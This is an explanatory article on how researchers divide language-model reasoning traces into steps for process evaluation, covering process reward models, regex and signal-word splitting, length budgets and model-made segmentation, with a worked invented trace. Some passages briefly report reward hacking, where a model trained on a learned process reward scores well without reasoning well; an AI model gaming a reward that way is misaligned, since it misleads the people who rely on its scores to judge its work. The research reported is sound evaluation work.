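# Dividing language model reasoning traces into steps for evaluation

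## What a reasoning trace is and why evaluators cut it into steps

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the full text that a language model writes between reading a problem and finishing its answer. In a trace for a mathematics problem, the model may restate the question, try a method, drop it, calculate and check the result before giving an answer. An evaluator who wants to judge this text and locate its errors needs to divide it into steps, but there is no agreed way to do this.

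A boundary is a point where one piece of the trace ends and the next begins. A segment is the text between two boundaries, whatever method placed them. A step is a segment that an evaluator judges as one unit, and a section is a group of consecutive steps on the same sub-problem. Granularity is how finely someone cuts the trace, from single sentences up to whole sections.

### Judging the answer and judging the process

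The simplest way to grade a model is to check its final answer, which is called outcome evaluation. In mathematics this takes very little effort. The answers in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, are whole numbers, so a program only has to compare two strings. Process evaluation checks whether the reasoning behind the answer is sound, so someone has to read that reasoning.

A right answer does not guarantee right reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. Asked how many masks he uses every two days, the model correctly answered 12, but it got there by claiming that there are "2 days in a day", an error that a string comparison of final answers would miss.

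To measure such failures, they had human annotators check the steps of solutions that reached the correct final answer. The trace error rate is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step. A model trained only on final answers and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%), but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. The size of this gap is uncertain because annotators disagreed about whether steps were wrong, even in grade-school arithmetic. The rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both annotators marked it, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one annotator is enough.

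A wrong step in mathematics can still lead to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues supposed that this seldom happens, which may be fair for grade-school problems but does not seem to hold for harder ones. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite results from ProcessBench, a benchmark of errors in solutions, where correct answers with invalid traces reached 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. One remedy is CoT-Pass@K, a measure described in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which a model passes only if at least one of K sampled traces reaches the right answer by valid reasoning. The problem also affects training. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), rewarding only the final answers of long traces can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach a right answer.

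A process reward model, or PRM, automates the reading. It scores each step of a solution, where an outcome reward model judges only the end result. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the basic form as

r_t = σ(f_θ(x, s_{1:t}))

Here x is the problem, s_{1:t} is the solution up to and including step t, f_θ is the network, and σ maps the network's output to a value between 0 and 1. Training compares each score r_t with a label y_t, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and minimizes the loss −y_t log r_t − (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t), which is very large when a score is confident and wrong. The labels can come from human readers or from rollouts, which are completions sampled from the partial trace. If most of the rollouts reach the right answer, the steps so far count as good. Engineers use the finished PRM to pick the best of several solutions,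 to guide a search while the model is still writing, or to supply rewards in reinforcement learning.

All of this depends on the index t. Somebody has to say where step t ends before anything can score it.

### When a step was a line

Dividing a trace into steps was easy in 2022, when Uesato and colleagues defined each line of a solution as a step, with the final answer on the last line. Their models learned this layout from GSM8K's human-written solutions or from examples in the prompt. One of their training methods also treated each line as a single action. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next line, the process reward model (PRM) chose one, and the cycle repeated until the model gave an answer or had written fifteen steps.

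The solutions were also short. After cleaning, the training data had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, or a little over six steps each. Annotators looked for the first line with a major mistake, meaning a line that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every line before it was labeled "correct", and that line and every line after it were labeled "incorrect".

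*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) extended the line-by-line step to the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. It was released with PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written solutions. Its process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems and clearly outperformed outcome supervision. Zheng and colleagues still present PRM800K as the representative example of human step labelling, and many later papers adopted its treatment of a solution as a list of steps, each right or wrong.

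### A trace with a detour in it

Reasoning models now write traces that fit this picture poorly. The short, invented trace below shows why. Real traces are far longer and messier. The problem is to count the integers n from 1 to 100 for which n² + n is divisible by 6. Each paragraph of the trace is numbered.

1. We need the number of n from 1 to 100 for which n² + n is divisible by 6.
2. The values are 2, 6, 12, 20, 30, 42.
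3. That is slow. Factor instead.
4. n² + n = n(n+1).
5. One of two consecutive integers is even.
6. So 3 must divide the product, which means n ≡ 0 or 2 mod 3.
7. There are 33 multiples of 3.
8. 2, 5, ..., 98 gives 33 more.
9. 33 + 33 = 66.
10. Check against the values listed earlier: n = 2, 3, 5, 6 work as predicted.
11. The answer is 66.

The notation in paragraph 6 means that n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 3. The answer and every calculation are correct. Paragraph 2 opens an abandoned attempt, a line of reasoning that the model starts and then drops, though this one contains no error. Paragraph 9 produces a candidate answer, a value that the model proposes before committing to it. Paragraph 10 is verification, which checks a result and derives nothing new. There the model tests its rule against the six values from the abandoned list in paragraph 2.

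Some of these paragraphs are hard to label as simply correct or incorrect. Paragraph 3 announces a change of plan, so there is little in it to be right or wrong about. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding errors in traces, which has to filter out this kind of text before checking anything, because a remark like "Let us consider this approach" makes no checkable claim. Paragraph 2 is true, but the derivation never uses it, and a single correctness label can't record both facts. Lee and Hockenmaier would call the paragraph valid because it contains no error, and would separately assess its utility, which is whether it helps to reach the right answer.

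Self-correction makes steps harder to label. Suppose the model had written 32 in paragraph 8 and changed it to 33 in paragraph 9. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an error carries over to every later step. Under that assumption, every step from paragraph 8 onward would count as wrong, including the correct answer. Rollout labels can make the opposite mistake. If the completions sampled after paragraph 8 also fix the error and reach 66, that paragraph is labelled good. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to remove these false credits by having a language model search each successful completion for a later step that explicitly corrects the one being judged. If it finds one, the completion counts as a failure for the step being judged.

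Longer traces are harder to follow. Chen and colleagues designed their tool for traces of dozens to over a hundred steps, and they first surveyed nine users about reading such traces. Four could not connect premises to conclusions at branches or corrections in the text. The sample was very small, though all nine knew reasoning models well.

Much of that length comes late in the trace. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) stopped models after every step and made them give their best current answer. In traces that ended correctly, the models could give the right answer within the first third of the steps on average, and verification and restated conclusions became much more common afterwards. This method measures when a model could have answered, which may be before it wrote the answer down. Even so, the invented trace has only two of its eleven paragraphs after the candidate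 answer, which is probably too few.

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, tried process reward models early in development and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that, outside narrow tasks, they found no clear way to define a single small step or to tell whether an intermediate step is right. A learned process reward also leads to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without reasoning well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers' own report, gives the danger of hacking as a reason for rewarding reasoning tasks by fixed rules.

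*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar failure. It cut traces at sentence ends, line breaks and explicit step tags, but no process reward it tried gave a useful training signal at any of three model sizes. It also varied the scoring method, so the cuts may not be the cause. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* had more success using its PRM as a training reward across several models, and found that reward hacking was rarer and milder, though still present.

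### Four decisions

Belkhiter and colleagues call the definition of a step "non-trivial" and note that it varies with the model, the problem and the research goal. They split traces at the blank lines between paragraphs. In the same year, Chen and colleagues treated every sentence as a step, citing the tradition of process reward models. The two methods divide the invented trace almost identically, since only paragraph 3 has two sentences. They differ much more on a trace whose paragraphs have five or six sentences.

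Choosing a delimiter settles only part of the problem. Anyone who evaluates a long trace step by step has to make four decisions, whether or not they notice making them:

1. Where to cut. Paragraphs 7, 8 and 9 could be three steps, or one step that counts the solutions.
2. What each piece does. Paragraph 1 restates the problem, paragraph 4 derives something and paragraph 10 checks, and it makes little sense to hold them all to one standard.
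3. How the pieces depend on each other. Paragraph 9 needs 7 and 8. Paragraph 10 needs the rule in paragraph 6 and also the list in paragraph 2, eight paragraphs back. A graph with steps as its nodes and these links as its edges is a dependency graph.
4. Which pieces matter. Most readers would say that the solution turns on paragraphs 4 to 6 and that anybody could supply the addition in paragraph 9, but there is no agreed test for this.

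The decisions affect each other. If an evaluator deletes the abandoned attempt as clutter, paragraph 10 will refer to a list that is no longer there, and its sound check will look like an unsupported claim.

### Which traces are open to study

None of this work can begin without the text, and for many of the strongest models outsiders do not have it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show their full traces. Chen and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Magistral among the models that return raw traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw trace of the company's open-weight model, and says its hosted models will not offer raw traces for now.

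The large closed models return either a summary of their reasoning or nothing. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini only in summarised form. The more recent GPT-6 Astra also returns summaries, according to the developer documentation of Vercel, a cloud company that offers access to many models. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini does too. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's current models return an empty field by default, and developers who want a summary have to request one.

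According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the change to summaries came with the Claude 4 models. Belkhiter and colleagues, however, list Claude 3.7 among the models that return only summaries, which conflicts with the AWS page.

The companies have a commercial reason to be cautious about releasing raw traces, which are good material for training a rival model. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* cites reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of attempts to extract or distil their models. Anthropic says it summarises traces to prevent misuse.

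Belkhiter and colleagues restrict their analysis to open-weight models because they need the raw text, and the three models they examine most closely have between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the evidence about segmentation comes from models like these, and most of it comes from mathematics. For now, only the developers of the strongest closed models can directly check whether it applies to those models too.

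A summary cannot replace the trace itself. Anthropic has a separate model write the summary, so anyone who cuts it into steps is segmenting the summariser's prose. A fair summary of the invented trace might include only that the model factored the expression and counted 66 solutions. It would omit paragraphs 2, 3 and 10, the only signs that the model had tried something else first and had checked its result.

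Cutting a trace into steps lets evaluators judge what the model wrote, but Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace does not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network.

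## Splitting at line breaks, sentences and signal words

Most researchers split traces into steps with a short program that searches the text for a pattern, such as a blank line, a full stop or the word "wait", and places a boundary at every match. The program is fast and predictable because it doesn't analyze the mathematics, but one reasonable pattern can cut a trace into twelve pieces while another leaves it whole.

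### Sentence ends and line breaks

A sentence rule cuts wherever a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before white space. Requiring the white space keeps decimals such as 0.5 whole, as well as paragraph 8 of the invented trace, "2, 5, ..., 98 gives 33 more", where a comma follows the dots. But the full stop in a numbered list item such as "1. Let n be even" has a space after it, so without an exception the program will produce a step that contains only a numeral.

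A newline rule splits the trace at every line break. It suited the line-by-line solutions of 2022, but reasoning models may break a line in the middle of a calculation or put ten inferences on one line. Most current work therefore splits at blank lines, which are stored as two newline characters in a row.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, describe a system in which several language models read a trace and report its defects. Each report has to cite a numbered step, so that a person can find the passage and check it. They considered the blank-line rule and saw several problems. It can cut through a piece of code, a derivation that runs over several lines, or a plain list of cases. Their replacement is this regular expression, a pattern in the notation that programmers use for searching text:

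`(?<=[.!?])\s*\n\s*\n+`

The program cuts at a blank line only if a sentence has just ended. The first bracket requires the character just before the match to be a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark, which stays with its sentence. The rest of the pattern matches optional white space (`\s*`), a newline (`\n`), more optional white space, and at least one further newline (`\n+`).

The extra condition matters most around displayed equations. Suppose the model had written paragraphs 4 and 5 of the invented trace like this, with a blank line after each part:

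> Factoring gives
>
> n² + n = n(n+1)
>
> One of two consecutive integers is even.

The plain blank-line rule splits this into three steps. One is "Factoring gives", which nobody can mark right or wrong, and the equation is separated from the sentence it completes. Neither of the first two blank lines follows the end of a sentence, so Wang and colleagues' pattern keeps all three parts together.

The drawback is that the pattern can make too few cuts. It puts a page of equations without punctuation into one long step, along with the first sentence that follows. It also still requires two newlines, so it finds no boundaries in the output of a model that separates paragraphs with one. They name this as a weakness of the plain rule, but their pattern has it too. Their benchmark scores don't show how well the pattern works, because the scoring used the step boundaries that came with the benchmarks.

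### Asking the model for headings

Another approach is to have the model mark its own steps. In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, He and Li (2026) wanted to measure how much each step changes a small model's chance of reaching the right answer. Ordinary step-by-step output often had no clear boundaries between steps, so they added an instruction to organize the reasoning under headings labeled "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on.

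The headings did not hurt performance. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.8% accuracy with them and 43.4% without. It followed the instruction to use the headings in 1,020 of 1,024 responses, but Gemma-4-E2B-it did so in only 772, about three quarters. A program that split only at "Step N" would have left the other quarter of Gemma's responses unsplit.

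He and Li therefore built a hierarchy of rules, which the program tries in order:

1. If the response contains a valid run of consecutive top-level "Step N" headings, cut at those headings.
2. If a separate "Final Answer" section follows, make it a segment of its own. If the answer merely appears in a box at the end of the last reasoning section, leave it there.
3. If there is no valid run of "Step N" headings, look for repeated top-level headings that name a stage of reasoning, such as "Analysis", "Calculation" or "Conclusion". Use them only if they yield at least two complete sections of reasoning.
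4. If none of this works, keep the whole response as one step.

The program also ignores heading-like text inside code blocks, tables and mathematical environments. It does not cut at ordinary paragraphs, generic numbering, answer choices, formulas or local subheadings. Under the third rule, a short preamble joins the first section of reasoning, although in He and Li's own illustration a one-sentence preamble remains a separate segment.

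The rules are designed to risk missing a boundary rather than mark a false one. That is sensible when each boundary will require hundreds of rollouts, but a response that reaches the fourth rule gives an evaluator no information about individual steps. The steps are also large. Qwen3-1.7B's responses averaged 8.6 steps on AIME24, a set of competition problems, and 4.5 on LogicBench, though one response to a MATH-500 problem had 48.

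These numbers may not hold for the long traces of reasoning models. He and Li switched off Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode for their main analysis, so the program split composed solutions. A raw trace with false starts would be harder to organize under neat headings. The instruction also doesn't help with a trace that already exists.

### Signal words

Other rules look for words that tend to open a new line of thought. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, sampled responses from two small reasoning models and annotated the steps in about fifty of them by hand. They noticed that boundaries often came with words such as "however", "thus", "so", "but" and "wait". Their program works roughly as follows, counting in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

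1. Extract the thinking part of the response.
2. Skip its first 200 tokens, where the model is usually restating the problem.
3. Search for the next signal word.
4. Reject it if it comes fewer than 100 tokens after the last accepted cut.
5. Otherwise move the cut back to the end of the previous sentence, so that the new segment opens with the whole sentence containing the signal word. If there is no earlier sentence end to move to, cut at the word itself.

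The minimum gap prevents a sentence such as "But wait, so that fails" from producing three cuts. It also lowers the cost of training, because at every cut Yue and colleagues ended the model's thinking and sampled five answers. They then used the change in the share of correct answers from one cut to the next to reward or penalize the text between them. Traces typically had 10 to 20 cuts, and cutting at every "so" would have made training very expensive.

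Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, use a fixed list of self-reflective markers and set the minimum gap in sentences. They also repair the segmentation after scoring it. Let Ŝ_m be the estimated chance of success at the end of segment m, based on rollouts. The score of the segment is the change it brings,

PR_m = Ŝ_m − Ŝ_{m−1}

Neighbouring segments whose scores have the same sign then merge into one, and a segment with a score of zero joins the run it falls in. If segments a to b merge, their scores add up to Ŝ_b − Ŝ_{a−1}, because the terms in between cancel. A badly placed cut inside the run therefore doesn't affect its total score, but one at either end still does. Merging in this way is also possible only after the rollouts have been generated.

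### Budgets and merging

The remaining option is to ignore cues in the wording and cut by length. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the trace into steps of about M tokens each, up to a maximum of K steps. If a long trace would exceed K steps, the program raises M until it fits. The program then moves each cut forward to the next line break. Li and colleagues call the resulting chunks semantically coherent, but the procedure ensures only that each chunk ends at a line break.

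Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, combine length with layout. Their system, PUMA, stops a model once its reasoning begins to repeat itself, which it detects by comparing each step with the one before. It forms the steps in three stages:

1. Split the trace at blank lines.
2. Give each paragraph a rough role (setup, calculation, self-correction, verification, conclusion or general reasoning) by searching it for simple text cues.
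3. Keep a boundary at enumerated paragraphs and at major changes of role, and merge short neighbours whose roles are compatible, aiming for steps of 200 to 1,000 characters. A tiny piece left over at the end joins the step before it.

The roles are used only to guide the merging. Segments have a minimum and a maximum length because they are later compared to detect repetition. A very short segment is too noisy for the detector to judge reliably, and a very long one can contain a repetition that the detector misses.

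Short steps are also expensive to score with rollouts, and He and Li work out why. Suppose a step changes the model's chance of success by Δ. To tell whether the change was for better or worse, with a probability of error of at most α, it is enough to sample

N ≥ (2/Δ²) ln(2/α)

rollouts from the point before the step and the same number from the point after it. With Δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, that is about 740 rollouts from each point. If someone cuts the step in half and each half contributes 0.05, the requirement rises to about 2,950 from each point. He and Li make this argument against scoring single tokens, but the arithmetic is the same for any finer cut. It does assume that the effect is spread out. When one decisive sentence does all the work, a finer cut would isolate it at no extra cost per point.

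### One trace under six rules

The invented trace shows how differently these rules can split the same text. The table assumes the model left a blank line between paragraphs and that the paragraph numbers are labels for the reader. The budget is in words, which are easier to count by eye than tokens.

| Rule | Segments | Paragraphs in each segment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence end | 12 | One each, with paragraph 3 cut in two |
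| Blank line after a sentence end (Wang and colleagues) | 11 | One each |
| 30 words, extended to the next line break | 3 | 1–3, 4–7, 8–11 |
| The five signal words above, with no minimum distances | 2 | 1–5, 6–11 |
| The same words with Yue and colleagues' minimum distances | 1 | 1–11 |
| "Step N" headings with fallbacks (He and Li) | 1 | 1–11 |

The only signal word in the trace is the "So" that opens paragraph 6. Cutting there separates the observation that one of two consecutive integers is even from the conclusion that 3 must divide the product. The reasoning actually changes direction in paragraph 3, "That is slow. Factor instead", but the rule doesn't cut there because the paragraph contains no signal word. The 30-word budget cuts right after paragraph 3, but only by coincidence. Its next cut falls between the 33 multiples of 3 and the other 33 numbers, halfway through a single count.

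The two one-segment results should not count against the methods that produced them, because this trace is so short. Yue and colleagues chose their distances for traces of thousands of tokens, and this trace ends before their program would finish skipping the introduction. PUMA's length target also suits this trace poorly. The trace is a little over 400 characters long, so length alone would allow at most two steps. Paragraph 11, at 17 characters, would join paragraph 10, which would put the check and the announcement of the answer in one step.

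### Where the rules go wrong

Separating an equation from its sentence is the most visible failure, and splitting only where a sentence ends mostly fixes it. The other failures are harder to fix because they come from inferring a text's logical structure from its surface features.

Methods differ, for example, in how they split lists. Wang and colleagues count it as an error when a boundary falls inside a simple enumeration of cases. Min and colleagues treat enumerated paragraphs as natural places to cut, while He and Li ignore generic numbering. Each choice is right for some lists. If a proof splits into three cases and each takes a page of argument, they are probably three steps, but "n = 1, n = 2 and n = 3 all fail" is one step even if the model puts every value on its own line. A program that uses only the numbering cannot tell these apart. Line breaks cause the same problem in prose,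 where paragraphs 7 to 9 of the invented trace look like three steps only because the model put line breaks between them.

This becomes a serious problem when comparing models. Suppose two models write the invented trace word for word, with the same single error in paragraph 8, but the first separates paragraphs with blank lines and the second uses single line breaks. Under a blank-line rule, the first model has one wrong step out of eleven and the second has one out of one, so their error rates per step are 9% and 100% purely because of formatting. The gap He and Li found between Qwen and Gemma shows that even a direct instruction about format does not remove this kind of variation.

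Splitting at signal words misses turns that the model marks with other words, as in paragraph 3, and creates breaks where the reasoning doesn't turn. One of the traces that Yang and colleagues print, from a small model working on a product over roots of unity, has several of these false breaks. "Wait, that looks familiar" leads straight into the substitution that the model was already setting up. A later "wait" introduces a check of the previous line, and another precedes a restatement of the formula just derived. The model also uses "alternatively" to suggest that the expression might be a quadratic, a few sentences after saying that it was one.

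Signal words sometimes do mark a turn in the reasoning. Yang and colleagues also show a trace about an isosceles triangle with two sides of 5 and a base of 8. A segment that opens with "Wait" casts doubt on the triangle's shape, and the estimated chance of success falls by 0.125. The next segment opens with "Wait, no" and returns to the correct reading, and the estimate rises by 0.625. A signal word is therefore a reasonable place to look for a turn, but a split there is poor evidence that one took place. The evidence is even weaker with a list like Yue and colleagues', which deliberately includes words that continue an argument, such as "thus" and "so", as well as words that interrupt it.

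### The case for rules

Rules remain common despite these faults. The obvious alternative is to ask a strong language model to insert the boundaries, but Wang and colleagues give two reasons for not doing so. The model may split the same trace differently each time, and it may not copy the trace faithfully. The second problem is worse for an evaluator. If the segmenter tidies up a line of algebra while copying it, the judge will read a line the original model never wrote, and may miss an error or blame the model for a new one. Yue and colleagues also avoided a second model because they thought it would add uncertainty.

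A splitting rule only chooses where to divide the text. He and Li, for example, find boundaries in the readable response and map them back onto the original tokens, which they leave unchanged. The prompt for headings is a partial exception because it changes what the model writes. It produces clean steps, but the model might not have produced the same trace without the prompt.

Rules also take little enough compute to run while a model is still writing. PUMA decides during generation whether to stop, and Min and colleagues say that their segmenter adds negligible overhead because it only processes strings. The segmenter is also deterministic, so they could split traces the same way when training their repetition detector and when using it. The cause of a rule's mistake is easy to find, because anyone with the pattern, word list and thresholds can work out why a boundary fell where it did.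 They can also rerun the segmentation on the same traces years later.

Wang and colleagues still regard their pattern as a stopgap. Ideally, they write, a model built specifically for segmenting reasoning would do the job.

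## Splitting by meaning and by the model's own uncertainty

The segmenter that Wang and colleagues hoped for would have to take a trace's meaning into account. Researchers were already dividing reasoning by meaning before long traces became common. *ReCEval* (Prasad and colleagues, 2023) used short chains of reasoning with marked steps, but a single step could still make several claims. *ReCEval* therefore split each step into smaller units, using a program that identifies who does what in each clause, and tested whether the unit that drew the conclusion followed from the others. Paragraph 6 of the invented trace would give at least two units, one for "3 must divide the product" and one for the remainders this allows.

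ReCEval made steps smaller, but long traces usually need larger steps, because splitting at blank lines leaves fragments that have to be joined. Researchers have tried asking a language model to place the boundaries, training a small classifier to find them, and cutting wherever the model that wrote the trace was unsure what to write next.

### Teaching a model to mark its own steps

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge model that reasons about each step before ruling it right or wrong. The judge needed steps that made sense on their own, but the blank-line rule again separated equations from the sentences they belonged to. In one of the paper's examples, the rule splits the simplification of a single fraction of complex numbers across pieces 9 to 13.

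They replaced the rule with three principles:

1. A segment has one purpose, such as setting up an equation, doing a self-contained calculation or stating a conclusion.
2. The lines in a segment form an unbroken line of logic. When the focus shifts, a new segment begins.
3. A new segment begins when the solution enters a new phase, for example when the model turns from solving for a variable to verifying the answer, or inserts an explanatory aside.

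Applying the principles by hand to the invented trace gives about six segments: the restatement (paragraph 1), the list (2), the factoring argument (3 to 6), the count (7 to 9), the check (10) and the answer (11). Most readers would probably divide it similarly, but the principles allow some variation. "That is slow" belongs with the list and "Factor instead" with the argument that follows, so a strict reader would split paragraph 3. Stating an intermediate conclusion also counts as a purpose, so "33 + 33 = 66" could be its own segment.

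Xiong and colleagues then taught small models to apply the principles while writing:

1. Sample 16 responses to each of 20,000 mathematics problems from the small model.
2. Discard the responses with wrong answers, and keep up to four correct ones per problem.
3. Have a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, copy each response eight times, with a tag at the start and end of every segment.
4. Keep only the copies that follow the format and reproduce the original response exactly.
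5. Fine-tune the small model on these copies.

The fine-tuned model writes the tags itself when it solves a new problem, so it no longer needs the larger model. The boundaries appear during generation, so Xiong and colleagues judged each segment as soon as it was complete and had the model rewrite any rejected segment up to five times.

The segments were larger than blank-line steps, and the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, hardly moved.

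| Model | Blank-line steps, before fine-tuning | Self-marked steps, after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.6 | 6.0 | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 | 6.8 | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The fine-tuned models wrote new responses, so the step counts come from different texts, and some of the drop may reflect a change in how the models write. The responses did become 4 to 5% longer, perhaps partly because of the tags.

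Having fewer steps reduces the compute needed for labelling, because Xiong and colleagues ran 16 rollouts for every step. For the 1.5B model, self-marking produced 3.46 million steps to label, compared with 5.46 million from splitting at blank lines. Even with the larger segments from self-marking, labelling the 7B model's data took about two weeks on eight A100 GPUs.

In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues test whether training on the larger segments also produces a better judge. They trained 1.5B judges on both kinds of step and scored them on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step of a solution. They used rollouts to label steps in two ways. An absolute label is good if any rollout from that point succeeds, and a relative label depends on how the success rate changed over the step.

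| Labels and training | Trained on blank-line steps | Trained on self-marked steps |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, supervised | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Relative, supervised | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Absolute, reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Relative, reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Self-marked steps helped only the judges trained by reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning is more sensitive to noisy data, and their segmentation removes uninformative steps. Another possible explanation is that these judges wrote an analysis before each verdict, while the supervised ones gave only the verdict. A judge that has to discuss a step may gain more from seeing a complete one. The gain was largest on hard problems. With relative labels and reinforcement learning, the score rose from 17.3 to 26.3 on olympiad problems but only from 46.3 to 46.9 on grade-school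 ones.

ProcessBench supplies its own steps, so these scores are evidence about the training data, not about whether the judge would do better on self-marked steps at test time. A verdict of "wrong" on a larger segment also locates the error less precisely. In the complex-number example, the model wrote z − i + 2 as (x + 2) + yi, when it should be (x + 2) + (y − 1)i. The blank-line rule happens to put this error in its own piece, number 12, while the self-marked segment that contains it also includes several other lines.

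The main limit on this evidence is that the responses were short, averaging around 700 tokens. Xiong and colleagues note that most open models that reason at length before answering produce more than 150 steps when split at blank lines, each only about 30 tokens long. They expect self-marking to be especially useful for these models but lacked the computing resources to test it. Their training examples also came only from solutions with correct answers, which probably contain fewer errors and abandoned attempts than the traces an evaluator would most want to examine.

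### Copying the trace exactly

Wang and colleagues objected to using a language model as the segmenter because it may rewrite the trace and because it may cut the same trace differently each time. The filter in step 4 above fully addresses the first objection. A program strips out the tags, joins the pieces and compares the result with the original. If the segmenter corrected a sign or dropped a repeated sentence, the strings differ and the filter discards the copy.

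Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, put the same requirement into a prompt. They had trained a 15B model to reason more briefly. To see how its traces had changed, they had GPT-5.4 divide traces from before and after the training into steps. GPT-5.4 had to copy each step character for character, and the copies, joined in order, had to equal the original trace. It had to keep filler and repetition, either in the nearest step or as a separate step.

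They also told GPT-5.4 to continue past the first answer, because a trace often continues with more checking, and warned it that a trace might break off mid-calculation. Without these instructions, a segmenter could easily treat the first answer as the end of the trace or add its own ending to an incomplete sentence.

However, an instruction is weaker than a filter, and Pardinas and colleagues do not report checking whether GPT-5.4 followed the rule. Their prompt also includes an exception that conflicts with the rule. If the whole trace would not fit in one response, GPT-5.4 was to return as many steps as it could from the beginning. Unless someone then segments the rest, this omits the end of the trace, where models do much of their verification.

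Some prompts produce steps that a program can't compare with the trace. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide traces into steps so that a second call could rate each one. They asked it to preserve hesitation and repetition and not to summarize, but the output format calls for a description of "what the model is doing in this exact moment" instead of the words of the step. A program therefore can't detect a missing step or find where in the trace a step came from. The second call also receives the full trace, so it may notice a bad description.

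The exact-reconstruction test checks only that the text is intact, not whether the boundaries are sensible. The invented trace would pass as one undivided block or with a cut after every letter.

For the same reason, the test doesn't answer the second objection. All eight of Llama's copies of a response could pass and still have their boundaries in different places. Xiong and colleagues reduce the practical problem by fine-tuning one model on the copies that pass, but that model may have learned inconsistent ways of placing boundaries. Running a segmenter several times on the same traces and comparing the boundaries would show how unstable it is.

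The test can also skew the sample, because a longer trace offers more chances for a copying error. Suppose a segmenter miscopies one token in 10,000, independently each time. A 700-token response then passes about 93% of the time, and a 4,500-token response, roughly 150 short steps, passes 64% of the time. Before training, Pardinas and colleagues' model averaged 16,600 tokens on AIME 2025 competition problems, and a response of that length passes 19% of the time. Eight attempts would raise that 19% to about 81%, but only if the errors are independent. If odd notation in the trace causes the error, all eight copies may fail. An evaluator who keeps only the traces that pass could end up with an unusually short and tidy set.

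Even if a segmenter copies the trace perfectly, its results can mislead when it also determines how finely to cut. Pardinas and colleagues found that their model used about as many steps per trace after training as before, with around 35% fewer tokens per step on correct responses. They conclude that it had learned to express each step more concisely. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 determined the size of the steps, and a segmenter that tends to divide traces into a similar number of pieces regardless of length would give the same result. The model's outputs on these problems had become 32% shorter, so with the number of steps unchanged, each step had to shrink by about a third. Also counting the steps with a fixed rule would help separate the two explanations.

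An evaluator can avoid the copying problem by numbering the sentences of a trace and prompting the language model for only the numbers of the sentences that begin new steps. A program then splits the original text at those sentences. The drawback is that a boundary can fall only between sentences.

### Model-made division against simple rules

A language model should place better boundaries than a text pattern, since it can follow the argument. The one direct comparison among these studies did not find any benefit from this. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, built a system that intervenes when a model seems to drop a promising idea too early. The system watches for phrases such as "Alternatively" and uses a process reward model to score the reasoning just before the switch. If the score is above 0.7, it takes the model back to that point and prompts it to continue with the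 idea. The process reward model needs the text in pieces, and Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of dividing it:

- DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, divides the trace according to a prompt.
- A program splits at blank lines and groups the paragraphs in fixed numbers, such as five at a time.
- A program treats every paragraph as a step.
- A program splits at signal words such as "alternatively", then divides any piece over 200 tokens at paragraph breaks.

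They measured how many of the 30 problems in AIME25 the whole system solved. The table gives this number, calculated from the published percentages, for five open-weight models.

| Model | DeepSeek-V3 | Grouped paragraphs | Single paragraphs | Signal words and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
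| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | 21 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

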